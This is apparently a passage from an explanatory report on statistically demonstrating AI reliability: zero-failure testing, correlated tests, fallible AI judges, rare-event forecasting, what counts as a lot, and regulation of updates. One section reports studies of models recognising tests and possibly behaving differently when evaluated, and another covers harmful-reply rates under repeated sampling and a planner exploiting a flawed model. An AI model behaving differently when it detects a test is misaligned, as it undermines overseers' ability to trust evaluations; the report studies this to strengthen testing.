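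If there are no failures, assessors with either kind of record need the same number of correct decisions for 95% confidence in a limit on the total failure probability. After one failure, they need different numbers. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't know the kind of mistake calculates that about 10 billion more correct decisions would restore the earlier confidence, while an assessor who knows it calculates about 10 trillion.

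The reason is that the same low total failure probability can be divided between false alarms and missed dangers in many ways. A good monitor might raise a false alarm once in 10 billion decisions and almost never miss a danger. If the record shows only that one failure occurred, the assessor can attribute it to a false alarm, which even a good monitor occasionally raises. But if the record shows that the failure was a missed danger, the assessor has to consider that a good monitor should almost never fail this way, so this one is probably not good. No amount of further success restores the assessor's confidence without evidence that even a good monitor must have at least some small probability of each kind of failure.

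The decision counts come from illustrative targets, and few systems will ever make trillions of logged decisions. But the error arises because the record doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, which is an ordinary omission. A developer would make the same omission by logging the dose assistant's mistakes only as "wrong answer", without separating overdoses from underdoses. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with such a record repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure kinds and use the lowest resulting confidence.

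## Do AI systems meet the assumptions of these tests?

If the dose assistant answers 2,995 questions without a failure, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.1%. This claim assumes that the questions are drawn at random from real use, that the results are independent, and that the checkers notice every failure. It also assumes that nobody in real use is searching for failures, that the assistant behaves the same way in the test as outside it, and that the developer leaves it unchanged afterwards. Engineers who test valves or flight software make most of these assumptions too, but all of them are harder to justify for language models.

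### Questions that differ from the test

A bound on the failure probability applies only to the operational profile the tester sampled. In the earlier example, moving the dose assistant to a geriatric ward raised its failure probability from 0.3% to 2.4%, with no change to the software.

A tester who knows roughly how real use will differ from the test can allow for the difference. If no kind of question is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most k times as high. Questions about kidney disease are 12 times as common on the ward, which gives a limit of 12 × 0.295%, or about 3.5%. This limit doesn't cover questions that the test left out. If they make up 1% of real use, the AI might fail on all of them, so the tester can't claim a failure probability below 1%.

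Deciding which questions are of the same kind is also hard, because a language model's reply can depend heavily on wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the models being tested. They then estimated how often small open-weight models would comply. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A test set that covers every topic can therefore miss wordings that make a harmful reply far more likely.

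The obvious fix is to draw the test from questions that users actually ask. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing 200 inputs from a larger set for people to label. A tester may favour inputs on which the model seems unsure, provided that the calculation gives those inputs correspondingly less weight. One such method found 75 to 85 failures, compared with 17 to 22 for simple random sampling. But simple random sampling was among the best methods for estimating overall accuracy, so favouring uncertain inputs helped more with finding failures than with measuring how often they occur. The experiment used DistilBERT, a small, old model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and was wrong about 10% of the time, so it provides little evidence about failures that occur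 once in 10,000 demands.

A new product has no usage logs, and old logs go out of date. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) suggests using past traffic or a small beta test, but notes that people may use a more capable model in new ways.

### What the sample never reaches

Even a fair sample can miss a rare condition. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this with code world models, which are programs written by a language model that simulate how an environment responds to actions. A planner uses the program to choose what to do.

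In one experiment, a cart moves along a track with a wall on it. A language model wrote programs to simulate the cart, using equations of motion that didn't mention the wall and a sample of 40 recorded runs in which the cart moved at random. The test accepted a program if it reproduced every recorded step. A random run hit the wall 1.14% of the time, so the chance that none of the 40 did was 0.9886⁴⁰, or 63%. In 10 of the first 20 samples, no run hit the wall, and every program written from those samples left out the wall and passed the test.

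The test was statistically sound. Forty clean runs support a bound of about 7% on the error rate at 95% confidence, and the programs were wrong on only about 1% of random runs. But the planner's own choices changed the operational profile. The largest reward lay beyond the wall, so the planner drove the cart into the wall in every episode and earned about as much as random movements would have.

Testing each program on fresh runs helped a little. Across all the experiments, 650 programs were perfect on the sample they were written from, and 40 of them, about one in 16, failed on an independent sample of the same size. All but one of the 40 failed only where they met the omitted feature. A second sample can also miss the feature. With the wall at the same distance, the chance that two samples of 40 runs both miss it is 40%. Aguilar Martín also found four programs with a barrier that doesn't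 exist in the real environment. Three of them passed the independent test and 100 further runs because no run went where the program had placed the barrier.

More random runs would eventually find the wall, but testing the places the planner steers toward takes fewer runs. For an AI agent, this means drawing tests from the situations its own decisions lead to.

### When 3,000 tests are worth 300

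Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. A system may receive a run of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault, for example when driving conditions suddenly change. A first failure may also corrupt the system's internal state and make the next one more likely.

Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*. If a test consists of groups of m related questions, n questions are worth about

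n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose the developer of the dose assistant writes 100 patient cases and asks about each in 30 different wordings, for 3,000 questions in total. If the correlation ρ is 0.31, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.31, or about 10, so the 3,000 questions give as much information as about 300 independent ones. If the assistant fails none of them, the developer can claim a failure probability of at most 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent questions would support. A correlation of 0.31 means roughly that the assistant fails on 31% of the wordings of a case it can't handle, so the first few wordings will usually expose such a case and the rest add little.

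A test with no failures to correlate gives no information about ρ. The developer has to estimate ρ from earlier tests that produced failures, or assume the worst and count each case once.

Long agent runs raise the same problem. Salako and Zhao's model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure directly follows another. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of its actions, but 90% of failures are followed by another. Failures then come in bursts of ten on average, and bursts start a tenth as often as independent failures would occur. This agent has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 consecutive actions without a failure, compared with 5% if its failures were independent.

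Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that results are independent. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes much too optimistic. In some scenarios, a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A perfect record is consistent with a reliable system, but also with an unreliable one that fails in long, rare bursts. An isolated failure followed by successes is evidence against such bursts.

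Testers usually try to make tests more independent by using more cases with fewer variations on each, and by restarting the system between tests. For an agent, they can treat a whole task as one demand, but this leaves far fewer tests for the same money. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) start a new session for every run, but they concede that nobody can verify independence for a closed model reached through a company's interface.

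### An AI judge that misses one failure in five

Large tests usually need an AI judge, because people can't read millions of answers. Suppose the dose assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 120 are wrong, and the tolerance is 1%. A judge that misses 20% of failures flags 96 of them, so the apparent failure rate is 0.96% and the policy seems to pass, although its true rate is 1.2%. If the judge also flags 0.5% of the correct answers, that adds about 49, and the apparent rate becomes 1.45%. Judge errors can therefore make the failure rate look lower or higher than it is.

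In a zero-failure test, as in the earlier case of three million answers, if the judge misses one failure in five, the tolerance that a clean result supports is a quarter higher. A tester who knows the miss rate can compensate by asking 373 questions instead of 299.

The miss rate is harder to estimate. If people collect 50 known failures and the judge misses 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is 10% to 34%. At a failure rate of 1%, people would have to read about 5,000 answers to find those 50 failures. The miss rate may also depend on how an answer is phrased. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 11 AI safety judges in which apologetic or wordy phrasing substantially changed the verdicts.

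High agreement with people does not by itself justify using an LLM judge's scores directly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated running statistical tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". For example, a judge that scores long answers slightly too high may agree with people on almost every answer and still consistently favour the wordier of two models.

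Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small sample labelled by people to correct the judge's average:

estimated failure rate = rate flagged by the judge on all answers + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the labelled sample,

where a verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example without false alarms, suppose people check 1,000 of the 10,000 answers at random and find 12 failures, of which the judge flagged 10. The correction is 2/1,000, and the estimate becomes 0.96% + 0.2%, or 1.16%. The true correction could lie anywhere between about 0.02% and 0.7%, so the tester still can't be sure that the policy exceeds the 1% tolerance.

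Other methods select which answers people should check. Ham and colleagues extend Wald's sequential test, in which the tester stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their procedure, SCALE, sends each answer to the AI judge, to a person, or to the judge and then a person. In simulations it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only the AI judge. If the judge's error pattern isn't known in advance, SCALE estimates it from a pilot sample that both the judge and people have labelled. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several AI judges with human audits, and its error bounds hold no matter when the tester stops.

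These savings shrink when the tolerance is very strict. To show directly that at most 0.1% of answers are failures the judge missed, people have to read about 3,000 answers and find no such failures, which is as many as they would read without the judge. The tester can avoid this only by measuring the judge's miss rate on known failures and assuming it will be the same on future ones.

### People who search for failures

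The failure probability is an average over all demands, so a bound of ε on it limits the chance of failure on any single demand only to ε divided by that demand's share of use. With a tolerance of 0.1%, an AI system could fail every time on a prompt that makes up less than 0.1% of use without breaking the guarantee. Someone who wants a failure will look for such a prompt and, once they find it, can share it with everyone.

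An attacker may not even need a clever prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse them. They counted the requests that got a harmful answer in the model's single most likely reply, and then in 10,000 randomly generated replies:

| Model | Harmful in the most likely reply | Harmful at least once in 10,000 replies |
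|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to those, but the arithmetic still holds. A prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance of success has a 63% chance of working at least once in 10,000 attempts.

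A search can find failures even when nobody intends harm. The cart's planner was only optimising for reward when it drove into the missing wall in every episode. Any system that optimises against an imperfect model or judge can exploit the errors in that model or judge in the same way.

Resistance to attacks needs a separate claim. If a tester draws 299 attacks at random from a particular automated method and all of them fail, the method's success rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only that method and a single attempt. An attacker with a success rate of 0.5% per attempt will probably get through within 140 attempts, so the claim also needs a limit on attempts, which the operator has to enforce. Jones and colleagues point out that searching for failures during a test may turn up ones too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs.

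### Models that recognise a test

A zero-failure test assumes that the policy is as likely to fail on a given demand in the test as in use. Language models can often distinguish testing from use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts with at least moderate accuracy.

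Models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

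Models can recognise a test without changing their behaviour, and the evidence that they do change it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap in compliance of more than one percentage point, and another which found that saying it is being tested has little effect on how a model behaves. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Recognising a test can also bias the results in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

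The more tests a model recognises, the weaker the guarantee may be. In the worst case, the model passes every test it recognises regardless of how it would behave in real use, so only the tests it doesn't recognise count as evidence. If a model recognised 45.5% of 2,995 clean tests, the other 1,632 would support a tolerance of about 0.18% instead of 0.1%. If it recognised 99%, the remaining 30 would support only about 10%. Adding more tests of the same kind is inefficient, and it doesn't help if the model recognises them all.

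More realistic tests are a better remedy, and real traffic is a good source for them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check for realism that compares how often a model's outputs identify the situation as a test in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. For Beam, the rates were similar except on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour changes. For buyers and regulators without that access, monitoring the model's failures in actual use is the most direct check.

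### Auditing by betting

All these repairs cost money, so methods that extract more information from each test are valuable. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets an auditor choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time. Ordinary statistical methods don't allow this, because an auditor who keeps looking for long enough will eventually find a result that looks significant by luck.

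The auditor tests the claim that no sizeable group of demands does badly. In the paper's experiments, the claim is that every group making up at least 5% of use has an accuracy of at least some threshold q. The auditor starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets against a group that looks weak. If q is 83% and the auditor bets that the group's true accuracy is 60%, each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.17, or about 2.35, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83, or about 0.72.

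If the group's accuracy is exactly 83%, the average multiplier is 0.17 × 2.35 + 0.83 × 0.72 ≈ 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor expects to lose. In both cases, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, whatever groups the auditor chooses and whenever they stop. A stake of 20 therefore refutes the claim at 95% confidence. If the group's accuracy is 60%, the stake reaches 20 after about 20 tests on average.

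Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with people 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor had no access to the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those with low agreement.

Passing a system takes longer than failing it. The auditor sets a budget of tests for finding a weak group, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the budget runs out. A pass shows only that this auditor didn't find a weak group. It certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists. In the experiments, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness.

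The method is good at exposing faults that an average can hide, such as the dose assistant's trouble with kidney patients. It doesn't estimate p, because the auditor picks hard cases, and it doesn't cover groups smaller than the chosen size. So the 20 tests can't replace the 2,995 needed for a tolerance of 0.1%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean test counts all successes equally, even though some may have been close to failure. To account for this, Jones and colleagues estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, which is how often the query would produce a given bad behaviour if the model answered it many times. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend to more queries.

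The forecasting method assumes that the extreme values follow a Gumbel tail, so the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The negative logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then 6.1 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and 4.1 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7%. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 answers would learn that a larger deployment will probably include queries that fail quite often.

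In one set of experiments, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000 queries for several kinds of misuse, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their tests of forecasting the worst query's risk, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

The forecasts rest on strong assumptions. Deployment queries must come from the same distribution as test queries, which rules out attackers who adapt. The trend must also continue beyond the data, and the researchers fit it to only the ten highest values, so a few unusual queries can shift it. The largest deployment they simulated had 500,000 queries, far fewer than a service with billions. The forecasts also have no confidence level, and an error of a factor of ten could mean a tolerance of 1% instead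 of 0.1%. They are more useful for deciding where to test next, or for warning an operator during deployment, than for certifying a policy.

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, 500 replies will contain none 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*. They sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activations so that it gives harmful answers far more often. They weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. If 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and their average weight is 0.001, the estimate for the original model is one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but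 it needs access to the model's weights and still relies on an AI judge to identify harmful answers.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate answers from the original model instead of building a second one. They repeatedly shift computation towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

For still rarer events, such estimates become unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. One established method searches for inputs that trigger the event and gives an estimate of zero when it finds none, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous product. Another tends to overestimate the probability, which may delay a safe product. Angell and colleagues could check their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies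 per query. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, a comparable check would take billions of replies per query.

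## What should count as a lot when the product is an AI model?

A guarantee covers only the collection that the tester sampled from. For valves, that collection is the lot, meaning units of the same type made under essentially the same conditions. Ten thousand copies of an AI model fit this definition better than valves do, but the copies are identical, so inspecting more than one would add no information.

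Manufacturing can leave a crack in one valve and not in another of the same design, so inspectors have to examine many valves to learn the defect rate. Copies of a model have identical weights. If the dose assistant gets the dose of one drug wrong, every copy gets it wrong, so an inspector learns nothing more by examining a second copy. (Many models choose their words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently, but so may one copy asked twice.) Tal, McCollin and Bendell say in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems* that when any product fails because of its design, there is no use in testing another item, because it probably has the same fault.

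Shared faults also change how harm is distributed. If 1% of valves are defective, a hospital that finds a bad one can take another from the shelf. But an assistant that fails on 1% of questions gives every hospital wrong answers to the same questions, and asking a second copy won't catch the errors. The developer can, however, correct the fault in every copy at once.

### Four candidate lots

What varies for an AI model is the demand, so a useful lot has to be a collection of demands or of outputs. There are at least four ways to draw its boundary:

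| Candidate lot | What testers can sample | What rejection means | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model version | Demands from across all its uses | The developer withholds the version | Its behaviour with a particular product's prompt, tools and users |
| A version in one use and configuration | Demands from that use | That product doesn't launch, though others may still use the model | Failures in small groups of demands, and the effect of later changes |
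| A period of live traffic | Logged demands and outputs | The operator pauses the service or restores an older version | Harm that the logs don't record |
| A batch of finished outputs | Outputs waiting for use, such as code changes | People review the whole batch | Faults that appear only once the outputs are in use |

A model version is the natural lot for a developer, and rejecting it is the only one of the four decisions that keeps a shared fault out of every product built on it. But a general-purpose model has no single operational profile. It may write poems for one customer and check doses for another, so its failure rate per request depends on the mix of uses, which testers have to make up.

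A version in one use and configuration does have a profile. The configuration includes the developer's instructions to the model, the tools it can call and the safeguards around it, since changing any of these can change the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad define the conditions of use very narrowly for self-driving cars. One of their examples covers a single software version in a city, by day, on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights and at 10 to 15 metres per second. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar unit for medical devices built on generative AI. The agency would test the final device as configured for use, "not the foundation model standing alone", according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

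A period of live traffic is a good lot for checking whether an earlier guarantee still holds, because it gives testers a sample of real demands. It is poorly suited to deciding whether to launch, because users have already received the answers by the time anyone rejects the lot.

A batch of finished outputs is the closest match to a box of valves, because the outputs differ from one another and people can hold them or send them back. The tianpan.co blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* proposes treating a week's routine code changes from one AI workflow as a lot. If 3 of 50 sampled changes are faulty, the team should repair those three, review every remaining change in the batch, and audit the workflow's recent work.

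The post recommends the standard industrial tables, which have the weakness described earlier for single lots. For 500 changes and an AQL of 1%, the tables require a sample of 50 with at most one faulty change. A batch with 7% faulty changes would pass about 11% of the time. The method also works only if the outputs can wait for inspection, which rules out a chatbot's replies to patients.

For a guarantee before launch, the best of the four options is to treat one version of the model, in one use and configuration, as the lot. That is narrow enough to have a real profile and broad enough to be practical for a developer to test.

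### An average that hides a bad group

Even one product can be too mixed. Suppose a general assistant has a tolerance of 0.1%, or 10⁻³. It fails on one in 100,000 of its ordinary requests, which make up 99% of the total. The other 1% are medical requests, and it fails on 2% of those. The pooled failure probability is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00021,

or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The assistant meets the tolerance with room to spare, while its medical answers miss it by a factor of twenty.

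A zero-failure test of 2,995 requests would include about 30 medical ones, and the assistant would pass it 53% of the time. The assistant would be more likely to pass a larger test that permitted some failures, and it should pass, because its pooled failure rate is below the tolerance. If testers drew only medical requests, they would expect a failure within about the first 50.

The tianpan.co post says that mixing workflows in one lot "destroys the statistics". This is slightly too strong, since the pooled figure is still a valid average across workflows, but a patient would want the figure for the workflow that handles their own case.

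The remedy is a separate guarantee for each group, which takes many more tests. For ten groups with a tolerance of 0.1% each, 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean tests per group, or 29,950 in all. That is enough if a failure in any group blocks the whole product, because a product with a bad group can then launch only if that group passes its own test, which has a chance of at most 5%. But if the developer launches the product for whichever groups pass, the chance that at least one of ten bad groups passes can reach 40%. To hold that chance to 5%, each group needs 99.5% confidence. Tal and colleagues list the requirement as 5,296 clean tests, so ten groups need 52,960.

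The zero-failure rule also tends to reject good policies here. A policy that fails on only 0.01% of demands in every group, a tenth of the tolerance, has a 5% chance of passing all 29,950 tests. Allowing up to two failures in 6,294 tests per group raises that chance to about 77% but requires roughly twice as many tests.

Testers can't give each kind of request its own lot, because every added lot requires more tests. Three patient characteristics with four categories each make 64 combinations, which would take 191,680 clean tests. It makes sense to separate groups when a failure would do much more harm in one than in another, or when there is some reason to expect different failure rates. Both reasons apply to kidney patients. The betting method described earlier can help testers find other weak groups before they decide which groups to test with large samples.

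### When an update makes a new lot

Tal and colleagues require testing to start again after a correction, without counting earlier results, because the new version is "a different product". There is a good case for applying this rule to language models. Engineers who change a few lines of ordinary software can often work out which functions the change affects, but retraining a language model or adding a sentence to its instructions can alter any answer.

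Under the strict rule, a developer who updates the dose assistant weekly must have 2,995 fresh answers checked each week, which takes a pharmacist about 50 hours at a minute per answer. If the product is built on another company's model, the developer may not control when it changes, because that company can update the model. Innolitics reports that FDA has specifically asked for comments on this case. A buyer who wants a lasting guarantee should therefore insist on a fixed model version, or at least on notice of changes.

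The strict rule has a less obvious flaw, which is that it forgets failures. Suppose a developer retrains a bad model 20 times, and each of the 20 versions is bad enough to have only a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The developer need not be dishonest. Anyone who keeps trying to fix a model and stops at the first pass is running this procedure.

The authority that accepts the results can prevent this by counting attempts. If it allows 20, it can give each a twentieth of the 5%, which raises the requirement at a tolerance of 0.1% from 2,995 clean tests to 5,989. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, it can give the first half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on. The first version then needs 3,688 clean tests, and each later version needs about 693 more than the one before. The total chance of accepting a bad version stays below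 5% however many attempts the developer makes. Both methods require the developer to report failed attempts.

### Testing again after a fix

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked on this problem for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator had agreed to show with 99% confidence that the software failed on at most one demand in 1,000. If a test revealed a fault, engineers would have to remove it, and Littlewood and Wright asked how long the next test should be.

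One proposal was to repeat the original test, giving no credit for the successes before the failure. This sounds cautious, but it also ignores the bad news in the failure itself. Littlewood and Wright instead start from a uniform prior and count every demand since testing began:

| Failures so far | Total demands needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the corrected software has to handle 5,635 more without a failure, which is more than the original test required. If it comes on the last demand of the original test, only 2,033 more are needed. The two tests require the same number of demands when the failure comes on demand 2,033.

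Littlewood and Wright prefer a second rule, which sets a requirement for future operation instead of a limit on the failure probability. For example, there must be a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. This also takes 4,602 failure-free demands at the start, but the total rises to 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two. It rises this much because the chance of a failure over a short future period depends on the average of the assessor's beliefs about p. With a uniform prior, that average is (r + 1)/(N + 2) after r failures in N demands, so the first failure doubles it and N has to about double to bring it back down. Under this rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the original test, even if the failure came on the original test's last demand.

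Both rules assume that the fix leaves the failure probability unchanged. Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for the repair, since nobody knows how much the fault contributed to that probability. They concede that a bad repair could make the software much worse and that their model leaves this out. This omission matters more for retrained models. The 2,033-demand retest relies on thousands of successes by the version before the fix. A cautious tester could keep the penalty for early failures but make the next test at least as long as the first.

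### Carrying old evidence across a change

Assessing a new version from zero may waste years of good experience with the old one. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) use the conservative Bayesian method described earlier to examine how much of that experience an assessor can still count. They add φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one really was.

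Suppose that the old version has an extremely long record without failures and that the new one has passed n tests. The guaranteed confidence that the new version meets the tolerance ε then approaches

φ(1 − g)ⁿ / [φ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − ε)ⁿ],

where g is a stricter failure probability that the developers aimed for. With no new tests, n is zero and the formula gives φ. So even an unlimited record can't make the assessor more confident in the new version than in the claim that the change did no harm.

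The old record can still save many tests. With a tolerance of 0.1%, a goal of 0.01% and an assessor who is 80% sure beforehand that the new version meets the goal, 95% confidence takes 1,731 clean tests without the old record. With a very long record and a φ of 90%, it takes 830. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) likewise finds that old evidence helps most while experience with the changed system is scarce.

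The words "however good the old one really was" are essential. If an assessor knows only that the new version was no worse than the old in 90% of similar replacements, a longer clean record for the old version can eventually *lower* confidence in the new one. Such a record is evidence that the old version was exceptionally good and therefore hard to match, so this replacement may well be among the 10% where the new version is worse. In one example, guaranteed confidence began to fall after about 500 million clean demands.

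The stronger belief is reasonable when the new version can fail only where the old one did. Adding an independent filter that blocks some of the dose assistant's answers meets this condition, provided that a blocked answer doesn't count as a failure. Retraining doesn't meet it, because a retrained model could fail on questions the old model answered correctly, even if tests suggest that it is better on average. The method is therefore more useful to developers who add safeguards than to those who replace the model.

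A change in the surroundings raises the same issue. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which they use to support 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios driven safely replace only about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and they leave updates to future work. Even this limited replacement depends on the list of difficult conditions being complete. If summer brings more cyclists and the list omits them, the 90% is too high.

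### Changes approved in advance

FDA lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell a medical device that uses AI. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This is a compromise between requiring a new approval for every update and having no control over updates. The details are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

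The 2024 text recommends fixing acceptance criteria in advance and keeping test data separate from training data. The protocol should also specify what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift in the inputs. Changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a retrained version doesn't meet its criteria, or the manufacturer wants to make a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but selling a device that departs from its authorised plan can be illegal.

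The plan must also state whether updates will be the same everywhere or adapt to each site, because this determines which copies belong to the same lot. If a device retrains itself separately in 50 hospitals, there will soon be 50 different models, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Uniform updates keep all the copies in one lot, but any fault an update introduces will be in every copy.

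A predetermined plan is a sensible model for other AI products because it makes the developer commit to a test before seeing the results. But a manufacturer that retrains every month could still pass a fair test by luck, so a good plan would also limit the number of versions tested or require a higher confidence level as that number grows.

Other countries may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. FDA is still asking questions about generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Innolitics, the paper's ideas include retesting a modified device on the same capabilities as before its launch, and accepting more uncertainty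 before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

### Lighter inspection for a good record

A valve supplier with ten good lots in a row can qualify for smaller inspection samples, and later for skipping inspection of some lots. An AI developer with ten good releases might ask for the same treatment. The request has some merit, because a record is evidence about the developer as well as the product. Littlewood and Wright note that an early failure may point to poor production practices. A run of successes should likewise be evidence of good ones. Ten successes out of ten give an 11/12 chance of an eleventh, or about 92%, by the formula for development methods given earlier.

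But the industrial rules require steady production, and a new model release is often a deliberate change of process, with new data, new training methods or a larger network. The developer's record then comes from an earlier process. If a regulator cut the test for the eleventh release from 2,995 questions to 300, a release with a failure probability of 0.5%, five times the tolerance, would have a 22% chance of passing, compared with almost none on the full test. Passing a bad release also has wider effects than passing a bad lot of valves, because it reaches everyone who uses the model instead of only the customers who receive one lot.

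The case for reduced sampling is much stronger when batches of outputs come from an unchanged workflow. If the same model version, with the same instructions and tools, has produced ten good batches of routine code changes, the next batch comes from the same process, so a team can reasonably review fewer of the code changes. The team should return to full samples whenever any part of the workflow changes, including a vendor's model update, and should keep reviewing some batches at random in case of unannounced changes.

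## What failure rates do other safety fields accept, and on what grounds?

Regulators and engineers have been putting numbers on acceptable failure since the 1960s. The numbers are hard to compare because their denominators differ, and so does the evidence behind them:

| Field | Accepted rate | Denominator | Who chooses it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, catastrophic failures | 1 in a billion | Flight hour, for each way of failing | Aviation regulators | Analysis, redundancy, controlled development |
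| Industrial safety equipment | 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000 | Demand | The operator, from a risk assessment | Analysis and controlled development |
| US nuclear power | 0.1% of the risk of death from other causes | Year, for a person living nearby | The nuclear regulator | Calculated accident risks |
| British workplaces | 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | Year, for each person | The safety regulator | The employer's case that it has done enough |
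| Medical devices | Often 1% to 10% | Unit tested | The manufacturer | Tests on a sample |
| Automated vehicles in Britain | No number, but as safe as a careful and competent driver | None stated | Parliament | Not yet settled |

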